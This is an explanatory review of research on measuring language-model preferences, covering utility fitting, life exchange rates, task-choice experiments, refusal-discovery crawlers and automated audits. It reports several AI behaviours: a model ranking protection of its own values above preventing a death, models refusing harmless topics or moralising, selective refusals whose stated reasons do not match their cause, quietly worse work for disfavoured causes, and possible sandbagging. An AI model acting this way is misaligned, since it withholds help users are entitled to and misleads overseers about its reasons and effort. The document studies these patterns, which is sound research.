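P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An outcome gets a large variance if the model's choices about it are erratic.

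The Bradley-Terry formula closely matches how a language model produces its answer. As Buchanan and Foster (2026) explain in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, a model gives every possible token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If the model can answer only "A" or "B" and randomness is at its standard setting, the difference between those two scores corresponds to u_x − u_y. With downloadable models, researchers can read this difference directly instead of asking the same question many times.

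Suppose a model chooses between three tasks, two at a time: editing a novel, sorting a list and writing property adverts. It picks editing over sorting 73% of the time, and sorting over adverts 73% of the time. Utilities of 1 for editing, 0 for sorting and −1 for adverts fit these choices and predict that it will pick editing over adverts 88% of the time. If it does, the same utilities fit all three results.

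Now suppose the model instead picks adverts over editing 73% of the time. Its choices are then intransitive (editing beats sorting, sorting beats adverts, and adverts beat editing), so no set of utilities can reproduce them. The best fit gives all three tasks the same utility and predicts 50% for every pair, which would make the model look indifferent even though it has a clear preference in each comparison.

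Researchers therefore count cycles as well as fitting utilities. A model that chose at random on each of the three pairs would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight equally likely patterns are cycles. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) also tests a stricter standard, which requires a model to follow the same ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair, and which the coherent example above would fail.

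An outcome can rank last even if the model likes every option, so a low rank doesn't establish an aversion. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) included "no change" as an outcome and set its utility to zero. A negative utility then means that the model tends to prefer no change to that outcome, which is much closer to an aversion.

### Consistency and capability

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models chose more consistently. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a preference cycle. As models grew, fitted utilities also became better at predicting choices on pairs left out of the fitting. The researchers concluded that language models develop coherent value systems as they scale.

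Studies of narrower subjects have also found far fewer cycles than chance would produce. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) had eight models compare films and found cycle rates of 3.8% to 12.7%. Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investments with different returns and risks, and the models' rankings were almost perfectly consistent.

The remaining cycles may not be random errors. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) repeatedly asked seven open models to compare jokes, city populations, atomic half-lives and people in the path of a runaway car. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. In nearly every combination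 of model and subject, the choices were more inconsistent than a single ranking with random noise could explain. This remained true when the researchers held the wording and option order fixed.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model uses several internally consistent rankings at different times. If so, an average could hide an aversion found in only one ranking. But their test assumes that every outcome has the same amount of noise. The Thurstone model that Mazeika and colleagues used lets the noise vary, so it can fit some of the patterns that would count against a single ranking under their test. It cannot fit a true cycle like the one with the athlete, because the outcome with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. The AI models were also inconsistent about populations and half-lives, so the inconsistency is not limited to values.

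### Exchange rates between lives

The best-known results of Mazeika and colleagues are "exchange rates" between human lives. They measured the utility of saving different numbers of people from each country and fitted a curve,

U(N) = a ln(N) + b,

where N is the number of people, a measures how much the number matters, and b is the utility of saving one person. On such a curve, going from 1 person to 10 adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100. The researchers discarded cases where the curve fitted badly.

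An exchange rate is the ratio between the numbers of people at which two curves reach the same utility. If the curves for Japan and the United States have the same slope a, saving M Americans is worth as much as saving N Japanese people when

M / N = exp((b_Japan − b_US) / a).

In GPT-4o's measured preferences, about 10 American lives were worth one Japanese life, and about 10 Christian lives were worth one atheist life. American lives also ranked well below Chinese lives, which ranked below Pakistani lives. The model's own wellbeing ranked above that of a middle-class American.

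Mazeika and colleagues read these as unintended values because they are morally troubling and arose despite OpenAI's efforts to control the model's behaviour. They also note that the model may deny valuing one country's people more if asked outright. More capable models, including models from different developers, had more similar utilities overall. The researchers suspect this is because their pretraining text overlaps. If so, these values could have arisen without any company choosing them. But models could agree that cures are better than wars without ranking countries the same way, so the overall similarity is only weak evidence about where the exchange rates came from.

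The exchange-rate formula can also turn a mild preference into an enormous ratio. Suppose a model chooses to save Japanese people over the same number of Americans 69% of the time. In a Thurstone model where both variances are 1, this is a utility gap of about 0.69. If a is 1, the exchange rate is 2 to 1. If a is 0.3, it is 10 to 1, and if a is 0.15, it is about 100 to 1. A large ratio can therefore mean that the model has a strong preference between nationalities or that the number of people has little effect on its choices.

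The prompt's wording adds another uncertainty because the model is asked to consider the state of the world that each outcome implies. For example, news that doctors have saved many people in a poor country might imply that the country's hospitals are improving. A model could prefer the news for that reason, without valuing the people any more highly.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of newer models but found that they did not predict how well the models worked. In one of its rankings, saving 60 people from Kenya, Ethiopia or the Democratic Republic of Congo ranked near the top among countries. The same ranking put saving 1,000 Christians first among religious groups, whereas GPT-4o valued one atheist as much as ten Christians. Exchange rates measured in one model therefore don't reliably predict those in another.

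### Option order and indifference

Models sometimes pick the same letter whichever outcome it stands for. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. When they offered GPT-4o $3,000 or a car, presenting the options in both orders, it answered "A" each time. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it took the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it took the car. Averaging the two orders counts "always A" as a 50% preference for each outcome, and this made the fitted utilities considerably better at predicting other choices.

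This is a good defence of the method for large differences in value, but averaging can erase a small preference that is real. A model with a slight aversion to one outcome and a stronger habit of answering "A" would also answer "A" in both orders, so averaging would make it look indifferent. Buchanan and Foster found a similar pattern with investments. Moving an option, or adding a third that was clearly worse, changed how strongly models preferred one investment to another, but rarely changed which one they preferred unless the two were nearly tied.

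Forced choice also prevents a model from answering that it has no preference. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison of lives with GPT-4o and the same 11 countries. They gave the model a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, and it chose that option for every pair of countries. When they removed the option, a hierarchy of countries reappeared. They averaged the ratings to measure preferences, so their results do not test the size of the original exchange rates.

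Khan and colleagues conclude that the hierarchy is largely a product of how the question is asked. But an indifferent model should choose each option about 50% of the time once researchers average over both orders, and GPT-4o did not. Training may also have taught it that "no preference" is the right answer to questions about whose life matters more. The two results are consistent if GPT-4o has a weak preference that it uses only to break ties. Such a preference could still matter when a user makes the model choose, but it is much weaker evidence of a bias than a 10-to-1 exchange rate suggests.

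Smaller format changes can also matter. Khan and colleagues gave five models survey questions about social and political opinions, and either reversed the answer scale or asked for a number instead of the full text of an answer. The models' answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between the populations of different countries.

### The surrounding task

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities they measured depended on how the prompt was written. They translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, changed the labels "A" and "B", reworded the question, and put it after long passages about software. For both GPT-4o and its smaller version, the utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes.

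Trhlik and colleagues varied the model's reason for choosing. They asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to make the same choices among 50 outcomes, either with no stated task or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models could reason briefly before answering.

The overall rankings barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. In the school essay, for six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's own values above preventing one death there. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three contexts. Someone who tested only the essay might report a worrying attachment to self-preservation that they would have missed by asking the bare question.

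These findings are compatible with the robustness checks. If nuclear war is always near the bottom of a list and a cure for Alzheimer's disease is always near the top, the overall correlation will be high even when outcomes in between change places. Context also mattered more than wording when Llama 3.3 70B compared countries on qualities such as beauty and democracy. Changing the context significantly altered its choices in 37% of tests, while paraphrasing did so in 10%.

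Trhlik and colleagues also report that exchange rates shifted by a factor of 2.47 for the median pair of outcomes. That factor compares the highest and lowest of five measurements, so noise alone would push it above 1. The typical shift between two contexts was a factor of 1.55. Their rates are also ratios of two utilities rather than numbers of lives, and such a ratio can change greatly when the second utility is close to zero. The 2.47 figure therefore can't serve as a margin of error for the 10-to-1 rate in GPT-4o, but it is a good reason not to treat any such rate as a fixed property of a model.

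### Varying the amount

Utilities can predict choices between familiar outcomes without representing a value that extends to new ones. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this by making outcomes gradually better or worse. For example, if a model prefers a working generator to a bicycle, it should also prefer an excellent generator to the same bicycle.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions of each outcome taken from the list that Mazeika and colleagues had used. This produced seven-step ladders in which only one property was supposed to change. Human reviewers corrected some of the ladders, and GPT-5.5 checked that the steps were in the right order. Of 146 ladders, 100 passed.

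The researchers then compared every step with 30 unrelated outcomes, asking each question 20 times, with the options swapped half the time. Each pairing of a ladder with an unrelated outcome gave a curve of seven win rates. A curve passed if the win rate never fell from one step to the next. For example, win rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 48%, 75% and 90% would fail because of the small dip at the fifth step.

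Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of the curves passed, even though the models picked the better step about 97% of the time when they compared two steps of the same ladder directly. GPT-5.4 with reasoning picked the better step 99.4% of the time, but only 58.6% of its curves passed.

Reasoning before answering usually helped:

| Model | Curves passing without reasoning | Curves passing with reasoning |
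|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Within the GPT-5.4 family, the middle-sized model was the most coherent both with and without reasoning, so coherence did not reliably increase with size. Ajayi and colleagues present this as evidence against the claim that coherent values emerge with scale. The result is suggestive, but three related models are a small sample, and the smaller ones may have been trained partly on the outputs of larger ones.

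The pass rate is also an imperfect measure of coherence. Even a tiny dip makes a curve fail, which may explain why the GLM-4.5 base model passed only 10.1% of the time even though its curves rose fairly smoothly. The researchers scored that model using its exact probabilities, so a dip too small to change any of 20 answers would still count as a failure. A completely flat curve, however, passes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, but its average win rates hardly changed from step to step, and only 58% of its curves showed a statistically reliable trend, the lowest share of any configuration. Some of its apparent coherence may come from not responding to the changes.

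A second analysis by Ajayi and colleagues was more favourable to the models. They used each step's position on its ladder to predict choices they had held back from the fitting. For about 95% of the ladders, these predictions were significantly better than predictions made with the steps shuffled. Most models therefore respond to the property in roughly the right direction, even if they often put neighbouring steps in the wrong order when each is compared with an outside alternative. This is enough to find a large aversion, but not to calculate a reliable exchange rate.

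Coherence also varied by subject. Without reasoning, models passed 68% of the time on life and species but only 38% on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text. The life and species average comes from four ladders and the personal freedom average from three, so a few badly written steps could account for much of the difference.

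### Screening for aversions

Forced choice is most useful for screening many candidate aversions with little compute. A developer could compare each of 1,000 topics with 20 reference outcomes, in both orders, using only 40,000 one-letter answers. The test would cover only topics the developer had already listed, and it could miss a taboo on a word, since a model may pick an outcome whose name it would avoid writing.

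Most of the topics the screen flags could still be false alarms. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 topics are real aversions, and the screen catches 9 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will flag about 59 topics, of which only 15% are real aversions. A second test with the same accuracy would leave about 11 topics, 8 of them real aversions, if the two tests' errors are independent.

Rewording the question is unlikely to provide an independent second test, because GPT-4o's utilities hardly changed with wording, even in cases where adding a neutral option removed the preference altogether. A better second test would allow "no preference", put the choice inside a different task, or vary the amount of the suspected topic. A model with a real aversion to writing about tax law should be more reluctant to spend three hours on it than one.

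## Preferences measured by making models do what they choose

Wang and colleagues measured revealed preferences by making each model carry out the task it picked. They tested 20 models from ten providers, ranging from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for about $800 in total.

In the tedium experiment, a model saw two lists of the same kind of task, one twice as long as the other, and had to pick one and complete it. The tasks were either tedious (converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, sorting words alphabetically or writing Roman numerals) or creative (crossword clues, one-sentence metaphors or joke expansions of acronyms). For most tasks, the pairs ranged from 5 and 10 items to 80 and 160. Wang and colleagues measured how much more often a model took the shorter list when the work was tedious than when it was creative, at similar output lengths, so a model that just liked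 short answers would score about zero.

Another experiment used 200 questions in the style of the website Quora. Of these, 180 were real questions in nine categories, such as troubleshooting, relationship advice and ethical judgement, and 20 were invented ones that the researchers call "leisure". To make the leisure questions, they let the models write essays about anything they liked, then had a language model write questions that might have prompted those essays. Each model made 900 choices and answered the questions it picked.

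The workplace experiment used 20 tasks from each of nine sectors of the economy in GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. Each model made 720 choices and began work on the tasks it chose. The researchers stopped this work after 300 tokens, but the models had no information about this limit, so it shouldn't have affected their choices.

### Position bias and Elo points

To correct for models' habit of favouring one position, Wang and colleagues randomised the order of the options and added a term to the Bradley-Terry formula. The log-odds that a model picks the first option are then

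u_first − u_second + a,

where a is the model's bias towards the first position.

They report the results in Elo points, the scale used for chess ratings, on which one unit of utility is about 174 points. A model picks an option rated d points above its rival with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A gap of 600 points gives a probability of 97%. The gap between a model's most and least preferred categories of question was typically larger.

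Some position biases were even larger. On workplace tasks, Llama 3.3 70B had a bias of 964 points, so it would pick the first of two equally attractive tasks 99.6% of the time. The correction keeps this bias out of the average but cannot recover the lost information. A choice between two such tasks gives about 1/65 as much information about Llama's preferences as the same choice by an unbiased model. Models that reason before answering had an average bias of 101 points on workplace tasks, compared with 417 for models that don't.

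### Obscenity, unwelcome truths and real estate

To find out what made models avoid a question, the researchers had all 20 models label 514 questions on 15 features. They then estimated each feature's effect with the others held constant. The last column of the table gives each effect as the chance that a model picks a question with the feature over an otherwise equal question without it.

| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo points | Chance of being picked |
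|---|---|---|
| Explicit obscenity | −463 | 7% |
| Honest answer likely to be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| High risk of harm | −120 | 33% |
| High potential to be helpful | +204 | 76% |

These figures depend on how reliable the labels are. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. Average agreement across the features was moderate, at 0.57. It was 0.82 for obscenity, 0.57 for both unwelcome truths and risk of harm, and 0.42 for potential helpfulness. Obscenity has the most reliable label of the four, but 94% of its labels were "none", so its effect, the largest in the table, depends on a small number of questions.

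The main figures also use each model's own labels to explain its choices. Wang and colleagues consider this a strength, because a model strongly avoids a question it considers obscene even when other models disagree. But whatever makes a model avoid a question might also make it label the question unpleasant. The majority label of all 20 models is safer to use, and it gives the same overall pattern, with obscenity, unwelcome truths and risk of harm still at the bottom.

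Among the workplace tasks, professional, scientific and technical services ranked highest and real estate lowest, with retail and finance also below average. Rankings varied more between models for these sectors than for the Quora question categories. The median correlation between two models' rankings was 0.53 for sectors and 0.79 for question categories, and a few pairs of models had almost no correlation on sectors.

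The evidence for an aversion to real estate also rests on just 20 tasks. Each model chose between each of these tasks and one task from each of the other eight sectors, making 160 choices in all. Testing 20 models doesn't make up for the small number of tasks, because every model got the same ones. If several of the real estate tasks involved filling in forms, an aversion to forms would produce the same ranking in all 20 models. Repeating the test with 100 new real estate tasks would be more informative than adding another 20 models.

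Every trial also required a choice, so a low rank alone doesn't establish an aversion. *Social Priors* (2026) reuses the choose-then-do test on 30 creative and 30 tedious tasks but lets the model opt out. Opting out serves as the zero point, as "no change" did for Trhlik and colleagues. The paper also varies who benefits, from a user who needs the work to nobody, which could show whether models mind tedious work less when someone needs it.

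### Are these preferences emergent?

Training explains some of these preferences fairly well. Developers train models to be helpful and to avoid harm, and an aversion to obscenity probably has similar origins. Wang and colleagues call many of the others "emergent", meaning that training objectives don't easily explain them. Companies want to sell models that do tedious work, so they have no reason to teach an aversion to it. They also wouldn't want a model to prefer abstract reflection to fixing a user's computer, or to dislike real estate.

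This is a good argument that nobody intended these preferences, but a much weaker one that training rewards did not produce them, because rewards can teach things that aren't in any stated objective. The fondness of OpenAI's models for goblins would have seemed emergent until the company looked at its reward signals. The aversion to unwelcome truths may likewise come from rewards for pleasing users.

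Tedium aversion might have a similar explanation. Unlike the three creative tasks, the three tedious ones have right answers. If a model gets each temperature conversion right 99% of the time, it will complete a list of 80 without a mistake about 45% of the time, but a list of 160 only 20% of the time. If training rewarded only perfect lists, shorter lists would have been rewarded more often, and a model might have learned to prefer them. Training rarely lets a model choose its own workload, so this may not be the cause, but the experiment can't rule it out. A useful control would be a task that is dull but almost impossible to get wrong, such as copying one short word many times.

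Tedium aversion was stronger in more capable models. Its correlation with a general capability index was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering. It was 0.58 among the nine that never do, which could easily be chance in such a small group. More capable models are also usually newer and trained differently, so even the stronger correlation does not show that capability causes the aversion.

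Nearly every model ranked leisure questions first, often by hundreds of points, but these were also the only machine-written questions in the comparison. The researchers told the model that wrote them to imitate casual human questions, but this may not have removed every difference. Testing machine-written questions about troubleshooting would show whether models prefer leisure topics or machine-written text.

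The models' free writing supports the idea that they are drawn to abstract reflection. A judge model labelled 84% of the 400 essays they wrote on topics of their choice "contemplative", and memory and attention were the most common themes. But the models had less in common when they had free time with a computer and web access. Claude Opus 4.6 drew mathematical patterns, for example, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. A taste that seems general may therefore depend on what the model is able to do.

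### Anthropic's task families and tournament

Anthropic also tests task preferences before releasing a model, as part of its work on whether models have interests that matter morally. In one test, researchers generate families of tasks that differ in a single property, such as difficulty, harmfulness or how much the model can decide for itself. They measure how often the model picks each version over a fixed set of reference tasks. This avoids much of the labelling problem, since the researchers change the property themselves. The test still depends on holding everything else fixed, which is hard for some properties. For example, a more harmful version of a task will usually also be less beneficial.

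Harm aversion was the largest effect that Anthropic found consistently across its models, but in the Quora experiment it was the smallest of the three aversions in the table. The difference probably comes from the tasks. Wang and colleagues removed 1,864 harmful questions from their Quora sample before the experiment, so even a "high risk" question was fairly mild, while Anthropic's tasks included revenge schemes and sabotage. The measured size of an aversion depends heavily on how extreme the examples are, so Elo figures from different sets of tasks are not comparable.

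Other preferences varied between models. Claude Mythos 5.1 (Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards), Mythos 5 and Opus 5 preferred tasks that called for invention and gave them freedom over the result. Anthropic found little sign of this in its other models. Mythos 5.1 and Sonnet 5 both preferred high-stakes work. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 also preferred tasks of medium difficulty to very easy or very hard ones.

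Earlier models were less likely to choose tasks that researchers presented in a cold or contemptuous way, but Anthropic saw no such effect in Sonnet 5. Of all the company's findings, the earlier models' aversion to contempt is probably the best candidate for an unintended one, because a curt user may have a perfectly good request. The difference in Sonnet 5 also shows that aversions can vary between models from the same developer, so testers need to repeat their tests for each release.

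In its other test, a tournament, Anthropic asked each model to choose between pairs of realistic tasks over 50 rounds and used the results to give 3,640 tasks an Elo rating. If every task appeared once per round, each model made 91,000 choices, covering about 1.4% of all possible pairs. With 50 comparisons per task, each rating would have a margin of error of roughly 100 points, which is precise enough to separate the top of the list from the bottom but not to rank neighbouring tasks.

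The 20 lowest-rated tasks for each model were harmful ones, such as covert sabotage, harassment and disinformation. This suggests the models have the aversions Anthropic wants, but it makes the bottom of the list a poor place to look for unintended ones. If a model disliked writing property adverts, that task might sit a few hundred places from the bottom, below every other harmless task but above all the harmful ones. An easy way to look for such cases would be to remove the harmful tasks and read the lowest-rated of the rest.

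Anthropic's description of these tests does not mention the models carrying out the tasks they chose, so the results may be closer to stated preferences than Wang and colleagues' results are. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the welfare assessment for the newer Mythos 5.2 "contained few surprises".

### Preferred outcomes as incentives

A model that cares about an outcome might work harder to bring it about. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested this on seven models. The researchers first fitted utilities to each model's choices between outcomes in four areas: saving people of various religions, saving people of various nationalities, saving animals of various species, and enacting policies. The utilities predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting.

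The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese text into English. The prompt described each task as a competition and said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three judge models compared the two entries without seeing the promised outcomes. The researchers used the same judging procedure to test other changes to the prompt.

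| Difference between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the entry from the first prompt |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome, rather than low-ranked | 51.2% |
| Plea to do the best possible work, rather than none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator, rather than "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause funded, rather than no cause mentioned | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes made no reliable difference. The 95% interval for the first result runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so a small effect is possible, but it would be at most about an eighth as large as the effect of a plea for effort. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear benefit from the preferred outcomes. The plea helped in 25 of them, so the models could do better work and the judges could recognise it.

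The result is less informative about outcomes a model actively dislikes. In three of the four areas, even the low-ranked outcome saved lives, and a model could prefer saving one group to another but still have good reason to do good work for both. When the cause was harmful, quality fell, most of all for grant abstracts, where the harmful version won only 29.9% of comparisons. The researchers had excluded outright refusals, so the models were producing worse work without declining the task. But the researchers had chosen causes that models had probably been trained to oppose, so the drop may reflect safety training and not the fitted utilities. A better test would use an outcome that a particular model ranks very low but that nobody would call harmful.

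### Advice, refusals and accuracy

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, found that preferences affect some kinds of behaviour much more than others. They tested five leading models from two unnamed providers. Each model compared 72 possible donation recipients in pairs. In separate conversations, a simulated user then asked for advice or help. These later prompts did not tell the model to act on its preferences.

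When a user asked which of two recipients to donate to, the ranking implied by the models' advice closely matched each model's own preference ranking, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. This may be weak evidence about hidden motives, since a model could treat "which do you prefer?" and "which should I donate to?" as nearly the same question. The prompt for advice also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to give their own view.

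All five models refused to give donation advice more often when it involved recipients they liked less, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. The reasons they gave did not reliably explain this pattern. Three of the models often said that the choice was a personal decision for the user, but they gave this reason in 96% to 99% of refusals involving their favourite recipients and only 51% to 61% of those involving their least favourite. If it were the whole explanation, it should have applied equally to all recipients.

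Testers would misread this aversion if they used an ordinary refusal test. If they asked for advice about one charity and received a polite remark about personal values, they might conclude that the model avoids all donation advice. They would need to repeat the request with many recipients to see that the refusals depended on who would benefit.

Preferences had much less effect on accuracy. Slama and colleagues asked the models yes-or-no questions about short passages and told them that correct answers would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference. In one of the two that did better, accuracy rose from 88.9% for its least preferred recipients to 89.5% for its most preferred. A user would not notice a difference this small, though it could matter over millions of answers.

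They found no effect on longer tasks involving web searches, programming and computer security. These tests covered only ten recipients per model and, the researchers warn, could have missed a small effect. The tasks may also have left little room for extra effort. The incentives study first used standard science, maths and coding tests, where even a direct plea for effort did not raise scores. It switched to writing because writing quality did respond.

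### Do models work less hard on tasks they dislike?

None of these studies directly tests whether models do worse work on tasks they dislike. Slama and colleagues changed who would benefit from a task, and the incentives study changed what the model would "win", but neither compared liked tasks with disliked ones. Wang and colleagues studied both kinds of task, but each model worked only on the ones it had chosen. Nobody has yet shown that a model with an aversion to real estate writes worse property adverts because of it.

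Researchers could randomly assign a model tasks it likes and dislikes, grade the work, then repeat the test while asking the model to try hard. If the request improved work on the disliked tasks much more than on the liked ones, the model had probably been holding back on the disliked tasks. If both improved equally, poor work on the disliked tasks would more likely reflect a lack of skill.

Until someone runs such a test, a strong preference in a forced choice should not count as evidence that a model underperforms. Slama and colleagues make a similar point about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. They tested whether preferences influence behaviour, which preference-driven sandbagging would require, but did not measure sandbagging directly.

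Even predictions about choices can fail in a new setting. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from their answers to direct questions, then used those estimates to predict what the models would do in the final round of several games, where planning for later rounds could not explain a mismatch. The predictions still differed from what the models did, most consistently in how much money the models themselves ended up with.

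An aversion is therefore most likely to show when a model has some discretion, such as when it recommends an option, decides whether to refuse, or picks which job to do first. A chatbot that answers one question at a time rarely chooses its work, but an agent with 30 jobs and time for only 20 has to, and it could skip the same kind of job every time while doing the rest well. A developer could test for this by giving an agent more work than it can finish, shuffling the list, and counting how often it leaves each kind of job undone.

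## Searches for taboos that nobody has listed in advance

Two kinds of search can find taboos that are missing from the lists that preference tests and refusal tests depend on. A crawler gets the model to name topics it avoids and then checks them. An automated audit uses a second model to probe the first for odd behaviour.

### Crawling for refused topics

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, use the term "refusal discovery" for the task of finding every topic a model refuses to discuss. Their method resembles a web crawler, which follows the links on each page it finds to reach more pages. It repeats three steps:

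1. Give the model a topic and get it to list related topics that it avoids. The starting topic is simply "a sensitive topic".
2. Discard any topics that repeat earlier finds.
3. Test the remaining topics for refusal, and use the refused ones as starting topics in later rounds.

A model that refuses to discuss a topic may also refuse to name it. The researchers therefore use prefilling, which means they write the first few words of the model's answer so that the model continues with a list. They keep only the first ten topics from each list because longer lists tend to be repetitive.

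The model's list could be wrong, so the third step tests how the model behaves. For each topic, the model writes six requests for help and is then given them as if they came from a user. The topic counts as refused if the model declines to write or answer at least half of them. An earlier version of the test asked simple questions, such as what the model thought of a topic. It missed refusals that depend on the kind of request, such as a question about the model's personal preferences.

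Requiring three refusals out of six prevents nearly all false positives from chance refusals. If a model refuses 1% of harmless requests at random, the test will wrongly flag only about one topic in 50,000. But if the model refuses 20% of requests about a topic, the test will flag that topic only about 10% of the time. The crawler is therefore much better at finding taboos than milder aversions.

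### A test with a known answer

Rager and colleagues measured how much the crawler finds by running it on Tulu 3, a small open model with published safety training data. The data cover 36 topics that the developers trained the model to refuse. The researchers report that the crawler found 31 of these topics within 1,000 prompts, though their breakdown by category adds up to 30, which matches the 83% they give elsewhere. Simply asking the model what it refuses found 28 topics and took fewer prompts.

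Both methods found all 16 topics that involve harm, such as privacy violations and harmful language. Of the other 20, the crawler found 14 and plain asking found 12. The topics that both missed included users sharing a dream and users asking for recommendations. An unintended taboo would probably look more like these 20 topics than the harmful ones, so the crawler's 70% success rate on them is a better guide to how well it would find one than its 83% rate overall. Even 70% may be too high, because Tulu's developers taught these refusals deliberately and an accidental taboo might be harder for a model to name.

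The answer key also contains only intended refusals, so finding an accidental taboo outside the 36 topics would not have improved the crawler's score. Some of the misses may be topics that the model learned to answer despite its training.

### Llama, DeepSeek and Perplexity

The researchers then crawled larger models with undisclosed training data. Three of these are related. Meta made Llama-3.3-70B, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a version of it to reason before answering (DeepSeek-R1-70B), and the search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's version to remove political censorship (R1-1776). Differences between the three therefore probably come from DeepSeek's and Perplexity's changes. All three are now old, so the results are more useful for testing the method than for describing current products.

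The DeepSeek model refused topics in all 12 of the categories that the researchers considered sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party, including Taiwan, human rights and the COVID-19 pandemic. Llama refused topics in none of these categories, although both models refused topics such as fraud and weapons. Asking the DeepSeek model directly did not reveal its political refusals. This result is the strongest evidence for the crawler, which was only slightly better than direct asking on Tulu.

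The DeepSeek model also refused some non-political topics that Llama answered, in categories including academic dishonesty and workplace issues. The workplace refusals may reflect an unintended aversion, because employees often need help with such issues. But the DeepSeek model wrote its own test requests and another model sorted the topics into groups, so "workplace issues" could include requests for help with firing someone illegally. An investigator would need to read the refused requests and try some plainly harmless ones, such as help with a leave request.

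Blank reasoning was another clue to what the DeepSeek model avoids. The model normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it left the reasoning blank in 96% of the refusals in a sample of 300 responses. It also did so before some longer answers that agreed with official party positions, so blank reasoning could help investigators find evasive answers that a refusal count would miss. This clue is far from conclusive, because about 40% of the responses with blank reasoning in the sample were not refusals, and some were just short answers to harmless questions. When forced to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, the model refused only three.

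### Refusals that came back

Perplexity's retraining worked on the version of R1-1776 that the company tested, but not on the quantised version it offered to customers. Quantisation stores a model's parameters less precisely so that the model needs less memory and costs less to run. The original, with 16 bits per parameter, refused none of the 12 politically sensitive categories, while the 8-bit version refused ten. Rager and colleagues report that Perplexity used the 8-bit version for a time in its public service for programmers. The company had fixed this by 8 April 2025.

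The experiment does not explain why the refusals returned, but rounding could do it. Suppose a parameter was 0.300 in DeepSeek's model and Perplexity's retraining moved it to 0.304. If the smaller version can store only multiples of 0.01, it will round both numbers to 0.30 and lose the change. Losing enough small changes like this could undo part of the retraining. (The numbers are invented, and real quantisation is more complicated.)

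Whether a refusal is unintended depends on whose intentions count. The DeepSeek model's refusals look like deliberate censorship, but in Perplexity's product the same refusals were clearly a fault, because the company had advertised the model as free of them. It seems best to judge a refusal by the published aims of the company that offers the model to the user, because that company chose the model and can repair or replace it.

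Under this standard, if a travel company builds a guide to Taiwan on a model that will not discuss Taiwan, the refusal is unintended in the guide even if the model's original developer wanted it. The refusal's origin still matters for fixing it, because a developer that wants the censorship has no reason to remove it from the next version. The crawler cannot identify the origin without access to the training data.

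### Audits by another model

Before releasing Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic ran an automated behavioural audit on Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version of the model. In each session, an investigator model received a short description of a scenario and acted it out with the model under test. The investigator could play the user, write the system prompt, make up tool results, and rewind the conversation to try a different approach. It could also give the tested model real tools on an isolated computer. A separate judge model then scored the session on several dozen qualities, including warmth and willingness to help with fraud.

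The audit ran about 4,100 sessions using two investigator models and about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of them written by hand. Some scenarios were meant to bring out surprising rather than harmful behaviour. This makes the audit more open-ended than a list of prompts, but people still chose most of the starting points.

Anthropic groups three measures under "inappropriate uncooperative behavior": refusing harmless requests, ignoring explicit constraints, and using tools recklessly. Overall, Mythos 5.1 did about as well as other recent Claude models, and it was significantly less likely to ignore constraints. Only the refusal measure is directly relevant to aversions.

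Elsewhere in the audit, Mythos 5.1 was about as evasive on controversial topics as recent models, but it scored worse than Mythos 5 on being a "wet blanket", which covers excessive discouragement and moralising. The audit also measures "internalized propaganda", which includes promoting the censorship norms of governments with poor records on free speech. This measure might detect inherited political refusals like those in R1-1776 if a scenario raised the relevant subject.

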